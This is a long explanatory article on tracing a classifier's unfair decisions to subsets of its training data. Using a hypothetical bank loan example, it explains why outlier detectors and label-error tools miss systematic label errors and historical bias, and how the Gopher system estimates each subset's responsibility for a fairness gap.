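# How training-data explanations expose data errors and historical bias that outlier detection misses

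## Biased models and the records they learn from

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail. Many of these models are classifiers, which learn from past cases to sort new ones into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". The past cases are the training data, and the outcome written down for each case is its recorded label. If a classifier favours men over women, or the old over the young, the cause is often in these records. A training-data explanation identifies the part of the training data whose removal or change would most reduce the unfair gap in the model's decisions.

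Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, introduced Gopher, a system that automatically searches for the parts of the training data responsible for a model's bias. They claimed that the records it finds may contain errors, traces of past discrimination or data collection faults that standard data cleaning cannot detect. Standard cleaning includes methods such as outlier detection, which flags records that lie far from the others or in sparse regions of the data.

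### How a classifier copies past decisions

A hypothetical bank has 2,000 past loan applications, half from men and half from women. In each group, 500 applicants have a good credit history, of whom 300 work full-time and 200 part-time.

| Applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good history, full-time | 300, all approved | 300, all approved |
| Good history, part-time | 200, all approved | 200, all refused |
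| Bad history | 500, all refused | 500, all refused |
| Approved in total | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |

The bank trains a classifier on these decisions to handle new applications the way the loan officers handled the old ones. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, likens the ideal result to a statistical lookup table. For every combination of input features, the table gives the share of past cases that ended favourably. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad, the best rule is to approve where that share is above one half and refuse elsewhere. Among applicants with a good history and part-time work, the share is 200 out of 200 for men and 0 out of 200 for women. The classifier therefore approves those men and refuses those women. If future applicants resemble past ones, it will approve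 50% of all men and 30% of all women.

A real dataset has far too many combinations of feature values to fill such a table, because their number grows exponentially with the number of features. Learning algorithms therefore approximate the table.

No step in this procedure checks whether a pattern should be copied. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, gives two examples of patterns a model might find: smoking is associated with cancer, and girls like pink. Learning algorithms have no general way to distinguish knowledge, like the first, from stereotypes, like the second, a distinction that depends on social norms and moral judgement. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) wrote that algorithms can "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers".

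Massachusetts has accused a real lender of conduct like the invented bank's. The state Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, alleges that Earnest designed one of its lending models, in part or in whole, to replicate its earlier and allegedly arbitrary decisions on another loan product, and that it never tested its models for unequal effects. Earnest denied the allegations and settled for $2.5 million.

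Hiding the applicant's sex from the model would close the gap in the invented bank's data, but only by refusing loans to 200 creditworthy men as well. The 400 part-time workers with good histories would form a single group, half approved and half refused, and a rule that approves a group only when more than half of its records are approvals would refuse all 400. If the data also included proxies for sex, such as job titles or shopping records that hint at it, the model could split the group again and the gap would return.

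Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the effect of biased labels on seven datasets common in fairness research. They changed favourable labels of the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones in the training data, then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. The models did not receive the protected attribute (sex, race, age and so on) as an input. One dataset used census records to predict high income. With the original labels, there was a gap of 8 percentage points between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women that the model correctly identified. The gap rose to 21 points when a fifth of the women's favourable labels were flipped, and to 55 when all of them were. Removing every woman from the training data also produced a gap of 21 points, but on most of the other datasets removing the disadvantaged group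 changed little.

Proxies explain much of the variation between datasets, because a model can be biased against a group only to the extent that its inputs reveal who belongs to it. In the census income data, the remaining features predicted sex with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In two other datasets, the features predicted race at only about 0.7, and even flipping every favourable label made no statistically significant difference to the gap. The planted flips were scattered at random within the group, but real unfairness is seldom random. The invented bank's 200 refusals, for example, correspond to flipping 40% of the labels of women with good histories, all of them among part-time workers.

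### Two measures of the gap

The statistical parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions:

P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)

For the bank's model, the gap is 50% − 30%, or 20 percentage points. Measuring it doesn't require deciding who ought to get a loan, which makes the gap easy to compute but also easy to close with bad decisions. *Classification* describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Its gap is zero, yet it hires more unqualified people from the second group, so that group's later performance will look worse.

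The equal opportunity gap looks only at the deserving:

P(approved | man, deserving) − P(approved | woman, deserving)

The equal opportunity gap depends on which applicants count as deserving. The usual practice is to use the recorded label, which at the bank is the officers' old decision. The model approves everyone the officers approved, 500 of 500 men and 300 of 300 women, so the gap is zero. If a good credit history is the standard instead, the model approves 500 of 500 deserving men and 300 of 500 deserving women, and the gap is 40 points. The same decisions look either perfectly fair or worse than the first measure suggested. *Classification* warns that equalising error rates "with respect to an inadequate target variable does no good". Anyone checking a model for bias therefore has to distinguish the recorded label from the true label, the outcome that the record was meant to capture.

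Pradhan and colleagues use "bias" to mean the size of whichever gap the analyst has chosen. Whether a gap is also unjust is a separate question that depends on whether it is justified and whom it harms.

### Explaining a gap by features or by records

Most tools for explaining a model work on its inputs. Two popular packages, LIME and SHAP, score how much each feature contributed to a decision. If the bank refused a woman who works part-time, their scores would show that her sex and working hours counted against her. That is true and useful, but it doesn't explain how the model came to weigh sex this way.

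Surve and Pradhan (2024), in *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning*, describe a fictional data scientist, Anne, whose credit model is about 91% accurate but roughly 10% more likely to rate applicants aged 45 and over as good risks than younger ones. Using SHAP and LIME, she learns that age, credit history and the state of the applicant's checking account matter, but she wants to find and inspect the training data behind the disparity. She might find mislabelled records, which an annotator could correct, or too few records for some group, in which case she should collect more, but she can't tell which from a list of important features.

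A training-data explanation for the bank would trace the model's refusal of these women to 200 records of women with good histories and part-time jobs, all marked "refused". In an example this small, a feature-based tool that examined combinations of features would give nearly the same explanation. But the training-data explanation also identifies records that someone can look up, each with a date, a branch and a case file.

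Gopher's explanations are subsets, or groups of training records that share a pattern such as "female and part-time". A pattern's support is the share of all training records that it covers, which is 10% for the 200 refused women. A subset's responsibility is the fraction of the measured bias that disappears when the analyst removes the subset and retrains the model. For example, if removing a subset cut a gap from 20 points to 5, its responsibility would be 75%.

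The broader field of data attribution mostly works with single records. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) calls attribution a central tool for improving and explaining models, but says its users still cannot tell how large the attribution error is in a given training run. Attribution methods typically estimate how each record affected the prediction for one test case, and *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) points out that they were not designed for biased labels. Pradhan and colleagues chose groups of records because they think sources of bias are rarely scattered at random. They expect systematic errors, which are more likely in records with certain attributes, so similar records share them.

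### Three kinds of problem

A label error is a recorded label that is wrong by the data's own labelling rule. Everyday examples in credit files include debts that belong to other people and living consumers marked as dead (US National Consumer Law Center [NCLC], 2026). A model trained on such files to predict default will sometimes learn from a default that the applicant never had. A study by the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, found that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports that could affect whether they got credit or on what terms.

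Historical discrimination is unfair past treatment that the data record accurately, so checking the records against the original decisions doesn't reveal it. St George's Hospital in London built a program to replicate its staff's judgements of medical-school applicants. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, the program matched those judgements 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record. A 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, said the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system.

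A collection artefact is a pattern that comes from how people sampled, measured, coded or processed the data, rather than from the people or things the data describes. *Introduction* cites Street Bump, a Boston project whose smartphone app detected potholes and reported them to the city. Wealthier districts had more smartphones. Even if every report were correct, the data would show too few potholes in poor districts and districts with many elderly residents.

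Some cases fit more than one category. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest's staff had to choose the reason for a refusal from a drop-down menu, and that they picked another reason when the real one was missing. Each such entry is wrong because the record is supposed to give the real reason, so it is a label error for anyone training a model on refusal reasons. But the pattern comes from the menu, and correcting entries one at a time would not prevent new errors, so it seems better to call this a collection artefact.

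Any of three causes could explain the invented bank's 200 refusals of women working part-time. The officers may have approved these women, and a faulty data transfer wrote "refused". The officers may have refused them because they believed a woman working part-time would soon stop working. Or the bank may have filed approved joint loans under the husband's name, so that only the refusals stayed on record as these women's applications. The table of 2,000 applications and the model trained on it are the same in every case, but the remedies differ. The bank needs to correct the labels in the first case and add the missing applications in the third. In the second case the records are accurate, and the bank has to decide whether it wants to predict its officers' past judgement at all.

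### The claim

In a paper at the 2022 SIGMOD database conference, Pradhan and colleagues write that the subsets of training data Gopher finds "may have potential data quality errors", or may reflect past prejudice or a bias introduced during data collection. They call such errors "not detectable using standard data cleaning algorithms", such as outlier detection. To expose the errors, they write, an analyst can combine Gopher with existing error-detection tools or with outside information on the data's provenance, which covers where the data came from, who recorded them, by what rule, and what anyone has done to them since.

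The claim has two parts. The first is that outlier detection, and standard cleaning generally, miss these problems. This is quite sweeping, but it can be tested directly by running the detectors on data with known faults. The second part, about how to expose a problem once Gopher has located the subset, is worded more mildly. Pradhan and colleagues say that provenance can help but don't call it indispensable. They also offer existing error-detection tools as an alternative, which is a little at odds with the first part.

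High responsibility shows that the gap depends on a set of records, but those records may have nothing wrong with them.

The bank example supports a stronger version of the second part than Pradhan and colleagues stated. If a failed transfer, a prejudiced officer and a filing rule can each produce the same 2,000 rows, no calculation on those rows, by an outlier detector or by Gopher, can show which one did. Real datasets have more columns, which may contain hints. Without such hints, an investigator has to look outside the table, at the original application forms, the officers' lending instructions or the script that moved the data.

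## What outlier detection and automatic cleaning flag, and what they pass

An analyst who finds a gap in a model's decisions will usually start with standard checks on the training data, which take minutes and need only the table. To try these checks on the invented bank, suppose its table also lists each applicant's age and yearly income, and that 40% of applicants work part-time, whether their histories are good or bad. The 200 refused women have ordinary ages, and ordinary incomes for part-time workers.

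### Values far from the rest of their column

The simplest check takes the mean and standard deviation of a column and flags every value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The interquartile rule uses quartiles instead. If a quarter of the values lie below Q1 and a quarter lie above Q3, the rule flags everything outside this range:

Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

Both settings are common. *CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) used them to study how data cleaning affects models trained on 14 real datasets.

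Suppose the bank's applicants earn $40,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $12,000 and quartiles of $32,000 and $48,000. The three-standard-deviation rule flags incomes below $4,000 or above $76,000, and the interquartile-range rule flags incomes below $8,000 or above $72,000. A part-time worker earning $24,000 passes both. Common values in two-valued columns also pass. If 1 stands for part-time and 0 for full-time, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so part-time workers are only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean. Women are exactly one standard deviation from the mean of the sex column, and refusal, the more common decision, is less than one from the mean of the decision column.

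These women stand out because they have a good history and were still refused, and neither rule checks combinations. An analyst who already suspected the pattern could add a column with 1 for the 200 women and 0 for everyone else, but the three-standard-deviation rule still wouldn't flag them. The column's mean would be 0.1 and its standard deviation 0.3, so the women would be exactly three standard deviations above the mean, and the rule flags only values more than three away. It can never flag a yes-or-no value that a tenth or more of the records share.

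The interquartile rule would flag all 200 in the added column, but only because they aren't zero. When more than three-quarters of a column's values are zero, both quartiles are zero and the rule flags every other value. In a column that counts past bankruptcies, it would flag everyone who has had one, even if the counts were correct.

### Records far from other records

An isolation forest examines whole records using many random trees. To grow each tree, the program picks a column at random, cuts it at a random point between its lowest and highest values, and repeats this within each part until records stand alone. A record with extreme values tends to end up alone after a few cuts, so a low average number of cuts across the trees marks an outlier. The analyst sets the share of records to flag. Li and colleagues set it at 1%, which at the bank means about 20 records, however many errors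 the table contains.

The 200 refused women match on sex, history, hours and decision, so no cut on those columns can separate one of them from the others. Only cuts on age and income can, and it takes many such cuts to isolate someone of average age and income. The 20 flagged records would therefore mostly belong to very old or very rich applicants.

Local Outlier Factor, the detector that Pradhan and colleagues chose to compare with Gopher, works with density. It measures how crowded a record's surroundings are, relative to the surroundings of its neighbours. For a record p, the program finds the k nearest records and computes a distance to each such neighbour o:

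reach(p, o) = the larger of (distance from p to o) and (distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour)

Taking the larger of the two keeps tiny distances in crowded areas from distorting the result. The density around p, and then the factor itself, follow from these distances:

density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the k neighbours)

LOF(p) = (average density of the k neighbours) / density(p)

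A ratio near 1 means that a record's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a ratio well above 1 marks an outlier. Suppose k is 20 and each refused woman is about 0.5 units from her nearest neighbours, on a scale that combines all the columns. She and her neighbours each have a density of 2, so her ratio is 1. A lone applicant who is 1.5 units from 20 neighbours with a density of 2 has a density of 0.67 and a ratio of 3.

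The group's size affects the ratio more than how wrong its records are. With 200 wrongly refused part-time women, each woman's 20 neighbours all come from her own group. If the bank had wrongly refused only five, and had no other applicants like them, most of each woman's neighbours would come from other groups and her ratio could rise well above 1.

### Labels that a model finds improbable

Confident learning looks for wrong labels directly. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, described the method and released it as an open-source library, cleanlab. It flags labels in three steps:

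1. Train a model on part of the data and predict the rest, rotating the parts until every record has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each label, take all the records that carry it and average the probabilities that the model gives to that label. The average is the label's threshold.
3. Flag a record if the model's probability for a different label reaches that other label's threshold.

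The bank's model has trained on the records of other part-time women with good histories, all of whom were refused, so it assigns the 200 women a probability of approval of 0. The threshold for approval is 1, because the model assigns every recorded approval a probability of 1. The library flags nothing and estimates that the table contains zero label errors.

Hiding the applicants' sex from the model doesn't help. The model then gives all 400 part-time workers with good histories a 0.5 probability of approval, and still gives the 600 full-time workers with good histories a probability of 1. The threshold for approval is therefore (600 × 1 + 200 × 0.5) / 800, or 0.875. The women's 0.5 is below that, so the library again flags nothing.

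It would do better if the officers had made the same mistake less often. Suppose all 200 women deserved approval, the model can see their sex, and both thresholds are 80%, which is more realistic for messy data than 100%.

| Women wrongly refused, out of 200 | Model's probability of approval | Labels that cleanlab flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | The 20 wrong refusals |
| 60 | 70% | None |
| 100 | 50% | None |
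| 170 | 15% | The 30 correct approvals |
| 200 | 0% | None |

The model learned from the same labels it has to check. It can flag wrong refusals while they are rare, because most similar women have correct labels. Once wrong refusals are common, it flags the correct approvals instead, and an analyst who flips every flagged label would turn the remaining 30 approvals into refusals.

Behind the method is an assumption about how labels go wrong. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on a record's true label:

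P(recorded label | true label, other attributes) = P(recorded label | true label)

The paper's example is a set of photographs in which people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. With this assumption, the paper proves that confident learning finds label errors exactly if the model's probabilities are good enough. At the bank, the assumption would require every deserving applicant to have the same risk of being wrongly refused, but the risk is 100% for deserving part-time women and zero for all other deserving applicants.

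Most early detectors of label errors made the same assumption, according to the benchmark paper *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023). Newer research allows errors to depend on a record's features. SimiFeat, one of the methods in the benchmark, needs no trained model. It compares each label with the labels of the most similar records, assuming that similar records should have the same true label. This doesn't help with the refused women either, because the records most similar to theirs carry the same wrong label. If the analyst left out the sex column, their neighbours would be a mix of refused women and approved men, and a majority vote would flag the men about as often as the women.

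### Why common, consistent errors pass

All these checks flag a value that few records have, a record with few others near it, or a label that differs from the labels of similar records. An error in one record out of a hundred can stand out against the 99 correct ones, but when an error affects every record of a certain kind, there are no correct records of that kind to compare with. Systematic errors in large groups are therefore the hardest for these tools to find, and they are also the most likely to make a model learn a false rule.

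Abdelaal, Hammacher and Schöning (2023) benchmarked 19 error detectors in *REIN*, including the three-standard-deviation rule, the interquartile rule, an isolation forest and cleanlab. In one experiment, they planted outliers and blanks in census income data at increasing rates. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged cells that are wrong with the share of wrong cells that are flagged. Scores rose until about 2% of the data was wrong, then gradually fell for most detectors.

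The exception was RAHA, which groups similar data, has a person label a few examples in each group as clean or wrong, and applies those labels to the rest of the group. At the bank, a person with the case files could label one refusal as wrong, and a tool like this could then find the other 199.

A detector that enforces rules can also flag all 200 refusals, if the bank gives it the rule that every applicant with a good history should get a loan. But that rule has to come from someone who knows how the bank was supposed to decide. A program that inferred rules from the table would flag none of the refusals, because it would find that sex, history and working hours together determine the decision, and all 200 fit that rule.

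Pradhan and colleagues' claim that standard cleaning misses these problems is too broad if "standard cleaning" includes tools that use a person's knowledge of the data. The claim is much stronger for tools that use only the table. This distinction may also explain why Pradhan and colleagues still recommend combining Gopher with existing error-detection tools, some of which use outside information.

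Even without such help, a detector can find a systematic error that makes a record's values inconsistent with each other. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020) built *Picket*, a detector that hides each value in a record in turn and tries to reconstruct it from the others. They planted random noise, systematic noise, and adversarial noise designed to mislead a model. Picket detected the systematically altered records fairly well, because the altered values no longer fitted the rest of the record, which made it hard to reconstruct.

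For example, if a script added a zero to the incomes of part-time workers at one branch, the new incomes wouldn't fit the workers' hours, at least compared with workers elsewhere. Adversarial records, by contrast, tend to cluster in a few places and look normal. Picket reconstructed them unusually well, so Liu and colleagues had it flag suspiciously easy records as well as hard ones. Neither check would catch the bank's refusals. Every decision in the table follows without exception from the other columns, so a refused woman's decision is exactly as easy to reconstruct as anyone else's.

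### Automatic cleaning on real data

Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, tested five checks on five public datasets about income, credit and heart disease, without planting any errors. The checks were the three-standard-deviation rule, the interquartile rule, an isolation forest, cleanlab, and a search for blank cells. The researchers first compared how often each check flagged privileged and disadvantaged groups, defined by sex, race or age. They then repaired the flagged data and trained 26,400 models to measure the effect on fairness.

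The detectors flagged much of the data, in one case 51% of a group. They did not consistently flag disadvantaged groups more often, and in most cases cleanlab flagged a larger share of the privileged group. Guha and colleagues suggest that errors may be spread evenly across groups, or that disadvantaged groups may have more errors but the detectors may be worse at finding them. They suspect that outlier and label checks mainly find errors that affect the majority, which in these datasets is the privileged group.

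The checks flag none of the 200 errors in the bank's table, so the second reading could be true. But that doesn't prove it is true of these five datasets. Nobody has a correct version of them to compare with, because their publishers removed the details that would link a record to a person.

Blank cells are the only type of fault that a program can recognise with certainty, and in four of six comparisons they were more common in the disadvantaged group. This gives the second reading some support, because the only fault that is easy to detect was also the only one that clearly followed group membership. It also suggests that standard checks can sometimes pick up a pattern related to discrimination, since counting blanks by group is a very standard check.

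Guha and colleagues replaced outliers with the column's mean, median or most common value, and flipped suspect labels. When they defined groups by a single attribute such as sex, cleaning outliers widened the equal opportunity gap in 48.7% of cases and narrowed it in 3.7%. It also lowered accuracy in nearly half of all cases, which they attribute to records that the detectors had wrongly flagged. If outliers had been an important source of the unfairness, replacing them should have narrowed the gap far more often.

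Repairing labels, by contrast, improved equal opportunity in 81% of cases and accuracy in more than 60%. But it worsened predictive parity in 47.6% of cases and improved it in 33.3%. Predictive parity compares groups by precision, the share of approved people who deserved approval. The repaired models approved more of the deserving people in disadvantaged groups, and also seem to have approved more undeserving people in privileged ones. The statistical parity gap widened in more than three-quarters of cases.

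The 81% figure is the study's best evidence for automatic cleaning. But Guha and colleagues did not correct the test labels, so their test counts people as deserving only if their recorded label is favourable. By that standard, the bank's model has no equal opportunity gap. A test whose labels have the same faults as the training labels can't show whether cleaning has helped the people harmed by those faults.

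For groups defined by one attribute, filling in blanks worsened equal opportunity in 37% of cases and improved it in 14.8%. For groups defined by combinations such as sex and race, it improved equal opportunity slightly more often than it worsened it. The most successful repair for blanks in text categories was to make "missing" its own category. This makes sense in one census dataset, where, according to the documentation, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question doesn't apply to them. Replacing those blanks with the most common occupation would wrongly record these children as having jobs.

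Guha and colleagues examined 60 combinations of dataset, protected attribute, fairness measure and error type. At least one cleaning method left fairness no worse in 53 of them and improved it in 30. A method improved both fairness and accuracy in only 17. An analyst can therefore avoid most of the harm by comparing several methods, provided that the fairness measure used is sound.

Li and colleagues had found outlier cleaning less harmful. It made no significant difference to performance in 61% of their experiments, improved it in 31% and reduced it in 8%. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different datasets and partly because they ran different tests. Half of Li and colleagues' comparisons tested two models on the same cleaned data, and the other half tested a single model on data before and after cleaning. Guha and colleagues trained and tested one model on cleaned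 data and another on uncleaned data. They also found a bug in CleanML's code that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method, so its comparisons between methods deserve little trust.

One CleanML result bears directly on the assumption behind confident learning. Li and colleagues planted label errors in four datasets by flipping 5% of the labels in one or both classes, regardless of the records' other attributes. Cleaning these datasets with cleanlab reduced performance in 18 of 168 experiments. On their only dataset with real label errors, it reduced performance in 9 of 14. Corrections by people worked better. The bug may not affect this comparison, because cleanlab was the only automatic method they used on labels. Still, one dataset is weak evidence, and real label errors can differ from planted ones in many ways.

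### Systematic errors planted on purpose

Real datasets rarely come with a list of their errors, so a direct test requires planting some. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAVAGE, a program that plants systematic errors and searches for the most damaging ones. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on Gopher, so the paper is not independent support for Gopher's claim.

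SAVAGE describes an error with a graph and a pattern. The graph shows which attributes affect the chance of an error in a given column. The pattern picks out the records at risk:

recorded value = F(the attributes in the graph, chance), if the record matches the pattern

recorded value = true value, otherwise

For the bank's faulty data transfer, the pattern would be "female, good history, part-time, approved", and F would change "approved" to "refused". If F acted only some of the time, the same pattern would produce the partial errors in the table above. SAVAGE represents missing records with a separate variable that determines whether a record enters the dataset. That would cover the bank's other possible fault, filing approved joint loans under the husband's name. Prejudiced refusals are harder to represent this way, because the officers did refuse these women. Those refusals count as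 errors only if the "true value" is the decision the women deserved.

Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables, with more than 1,100 incomplete columns, to find out how common such patterns are. For each incomplete column, they trained a model to predict from the other columns which cells were blank. The model's F1 score was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, for 91% of the columns. They conclude that missing values are mostly systematic.

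That seems right, but systematic blanks aren't necessarily errors. Many could be like the missing occupations of children, which are perfectly predictable and correct. A high score is also easy to reach in a mostly empty column. If the score measures success at finding blanks, guessing "blank" every time gives more than 0.9 once about 82% of the cells are blank. The figure also covers only blanks, so it doesn't show how often wrong labels follow a pattern.

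In the main experiments, SAVAGE corrupted the training data, ran an automatic cleaning tool, trained a model and tested it on clean data. It repeated this many times, changing the pattern of corruption to make the model perform worse. The table gives the AUC of models trained on census income data cleaned with BoostClean. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower is worse.

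| Share of rows with planted blanks | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks placed at random (worst of 100 attempts) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Blanks placed by SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

BoostClean handled random blanks in half the rows, but not strategically placed blanks in a tenth of them. Label errors and missing records were even more damaging. On employee resignation data, every cleaning tool scored below 0.45 when either problem affected 25% of the records. Methods designed to improve fairness also performed poorly. With label errors in 10% of the census records, the equal opportunity gap was 22 percentage points for a model without any correction. It rose to 49 with reweighing, a common technique that gives some training records more weight than others.

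These are worst cases that SAVAGE found through an extensive search. In one experiment on the employee data, Zhu and colleagues tried all 5,619 possible graphs for blanks in a single column and tuned each one to do as much harm as possible. AUC fell by less than 0.08 for 4,885 of them (87%) and by 0.24 or more for only 16. Most systematic patterns of blanks were therefore fairly harmless, at least with this dataset and cleaning tool. The most damaging ones tended to depend on the label, as when blanks are concentrated among people who have the disease the model is meant to predict.

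The experiments also test something slightly different from Pradhan and colleagues' claim. Zhu and colleagues evaluated tools that repair data automatically, and did not run the outlier detectors or cleanlab. Missing values are trivial to find, so the tools failed at filling them in correctly. The experiments with wrong labels come closer to testing the claim, because nothing in a record marks its label as wrong. They show that automatic cleaning can fail badly on systematic label errors, but not how often it fails on the ones that occur in practice.

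### Outliers among gradients

The checks on the bank's table failed partly because they looked at the records' values, which were ordinary. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, run outlier detection on gradients instead. For each training record, they compute the gradient of the model's error, a list of numbers that describes how the record would push each of the model's parameters if training continued. A record whose label contradicts what the model has learned has a large gradient or one that points in an unusual direction. They then apply an isolation forest to the gradients or flag the records with the largest ones.

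On a small artificial dataset with 250 training points, 20 of them mislabelled, the isolation forest correctly classified 96% of the points as mislabelled or not. Three established methods for finding label errors reached 82%. Removing the flagged points and retraining raised the model's accuracy from 90% to 96%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10N, a photo dataset with real labelling mistakes by crowd workers. In its noisiest version, where 40% of the labels are wrong, removing the 5% of images with the largest gradients raised accuracy from 82.3% to 84.2%.

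Some outlier detectors can find errors in records with ordinary values because they measure how much a record conflicts with a model. For example, a mislabelled photograph of a cat can look like any other photograph of a cat and still have an unusual gradient.

Chhabra and colleagues, however, rely on harmful records being a small minority. They argue that this holds for any model that has finished training, because training reduces the average error over all records. The argument works for records that raise the model's overall error, but a group of records with consistent wrong labels may not raise it, because the model can learn them.

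The bank shows the difference. In logistic regression, a simple and widely used type of classifier, the gradient for one record is:

(p − y) × x

Here p is the model's probability of approval, y is 1 for a recorded approval and 0 for a refusal, and x is the list of the record's features. If the officers wrongly refuse 20 of the 200 women, a model that fits the data well gives all 200 a p of about 0.9. Then p − y is about 0.9 for the 20 wrong refusals and about −0.1 for the 180 correct approvals, so the errors stand out. If the officers refuse all 200, p is close to 0 and y is 0, so the women's gradients almost vanish and are among the least remarkable in the table.

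The method also doesn't account for fairness. It is based on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a given record, but it omits the part of the formula that specifies which outcome the analyst cares about. It therefore can't distinguish a record that widens the gap between men and women from one that only makes the model less accurate.

Hiding the applicants' sex from the model would make the gradients larger. The model would give all 400 part-time workers with good histories a p of 0.5, while fitting everyone else almost perfectly. Outlier detection could then pick out these 400 people, which none of the checks on the records did. But p − y would be 0.5 for the refused women and −0.5 for the approved men. With a limit of 5%, the analyst would remove 100 of the 400 records, and couldn't use the size of the gradients to choose the women's refusals over the men's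 approvals.

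## Tracing a model's bias to a subset of its training data

Gopher starts with the gap between groups, which the checks above do not use to flag records. An analyst supplies a model, its training data, a fairness measure and test cases not used in training. Gopher returns a short list of patterns, such as "female and aged 45 or over", and the effect of deleting the records that match each one.

### Scoring a subset

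For a subset S of the training data, Pradhan and colleagues define responsibility as:

R(S) = (gap of the original model − gap of the model retrained without S) / (gap of the original model)

Both gaps are measured on the same test cases. A negative value means the deletion widened the gap. A subset counts as a root cause only if deleting it shrinks the gap without reversing it. For example, a subset doesn't qualify if deleting it turns a 20-point advantage for men into a 5-point advantage for women.

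The invented bank's model has a statistical parity gap of 20 points. Suppose the analyst deletes the 200 refused women and the retrained model approves everyone with a good history. We have to assume this result because the remaining data contain no women with good histories and part-time work. The model has to extrapolate from full-time women and part-time men, and the officers approved everyone with a good history in both groups. Under this assumption, the model approves 50% of men and 50% of women. The gap falls to 0, so the responsibility of the 200 records is (20 − 0) / 20, or 1.

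Deleting all 1,000 women would also close the gap, since a model trained only on the men would approve everyone with a good history. Gopher favours smaller subsets by ranking them on responsibility divided by support, which Pradhan and colleagues call interestingness. The 200 women have a support of 0.1, so their score is 1 / 0.1, or 10. The score for all 1,000 women is 1 / 0.5, or 2.

### Estimating a deletion without retraining

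Retraining the model for every possible subset would take too long, so Gopher uses influence functions to estimate how each deletion would change the model's parameters, the numbers it learns from the data. For a training set of n records, the first-order estimate for deleting S is:

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g(S)

g(S) is the sum of the gradients of the records in S, and measures how strongly these records pull on each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the model's average error curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into a movement. A parameter that many records hold in place moves little, while one that depends on few records moves a lot.

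This estimate adds up the effects of deleting each record alone. Similar records make that inaccurate, because each deletion leaves fewer records to hold the same parameters in place. A second-order estimate corrects for this. For a subset of m records, it is:

change in parameters ≈ 1/(n − m) × [I − m/(n − m) × (I − H⁻¹ × H(S))] × H⁻¹ × g(S)

Pradhan and colleagues write the formula for adding weight to S, so deleting S reverses the sign of the correction. The factor 1/(n − m) reflects the smaller dataset that remains. H(S) is the average curvature for the records in S alone, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. If S has the same curvature as the whole dataset, the bracketed expression equals I and has no effect. If S constrains some parameters more tightly than the average record does, the bracketed expression increases the estimated change.

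A one-parameter model of the bank's data shows the size of these corrections. The model ignores sex, and its parameter is the predicted approval rate for the 400 part-time workers with good histories. It minimises half the squared error, so the parameter is 0.5, the average for the 200 approved men and 200 refused women. H is 0.2, because 400 of the 2,000 records affect the parameter, and g(S) for the women is 200 × 0.5, or 100.

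| Method | Approval rate after deleting the 200 women |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.75 |
| Second-order estimate | 0.90 |
| Retraining | 1.00 |

The first-order estimate captures only half of the true change, even in a model this simple. The second-order estimate captures 80%.

Gopher then converts the change in parameters into a change in the gap:

change in gap ≈ (gradient of the gap with respect to the parameters) · (change in parameters)

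On German credit data, second-order estimates came closer to the results of retraining than first-order ones, especially for large subsets. For deletions of up to a tenth of the data, influence functions were as much as 10,000 times faster than retraining. Pradhan and colleagues retrained the model for the subsets on their final lists and reported the true effects, so a poor estimate can make Gopher miss a subset but can't inflate the published results.

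### Searching the patterns

The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of features. Gopher narrows them down with a method originally developed to find products that shoppers often buy together:

1. List every pattern with one condition, such as "female" or "part-time", and discard those below a minimum support.
2. Merge pairs of patterns that differ in only one condition.
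3. Keep a merged pattern if it has enough support and a higher estimated responsibility than both of the patterns it came from.
4. Repeat with longer patterns until no new ones survive.
5. Sort the survivors by score and go down the list, skipping any pattern that shares too many of its records with one already chosen.

The minimum support greatly shortens the search. Adding a condition can never make a group larger, so once a pattern falls below the minimum, the program can skip every longer version of it. On the German data, searching patterns with up to four conditions took 17.5 seconds, and searching patterns with up to six took almost 25 minutes.

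The third step keeps explanations short, but it can discard the best one. In the bank's data, "female" alone has a responsibility of 1, and no subset can exceed 1 without reversing the gap. If the search used exact responsibilities, it would drop "female and part-time" and never reach the 200 refused women. It would report a broader group, and the analyst would have to find those women within it.

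### The German credit results

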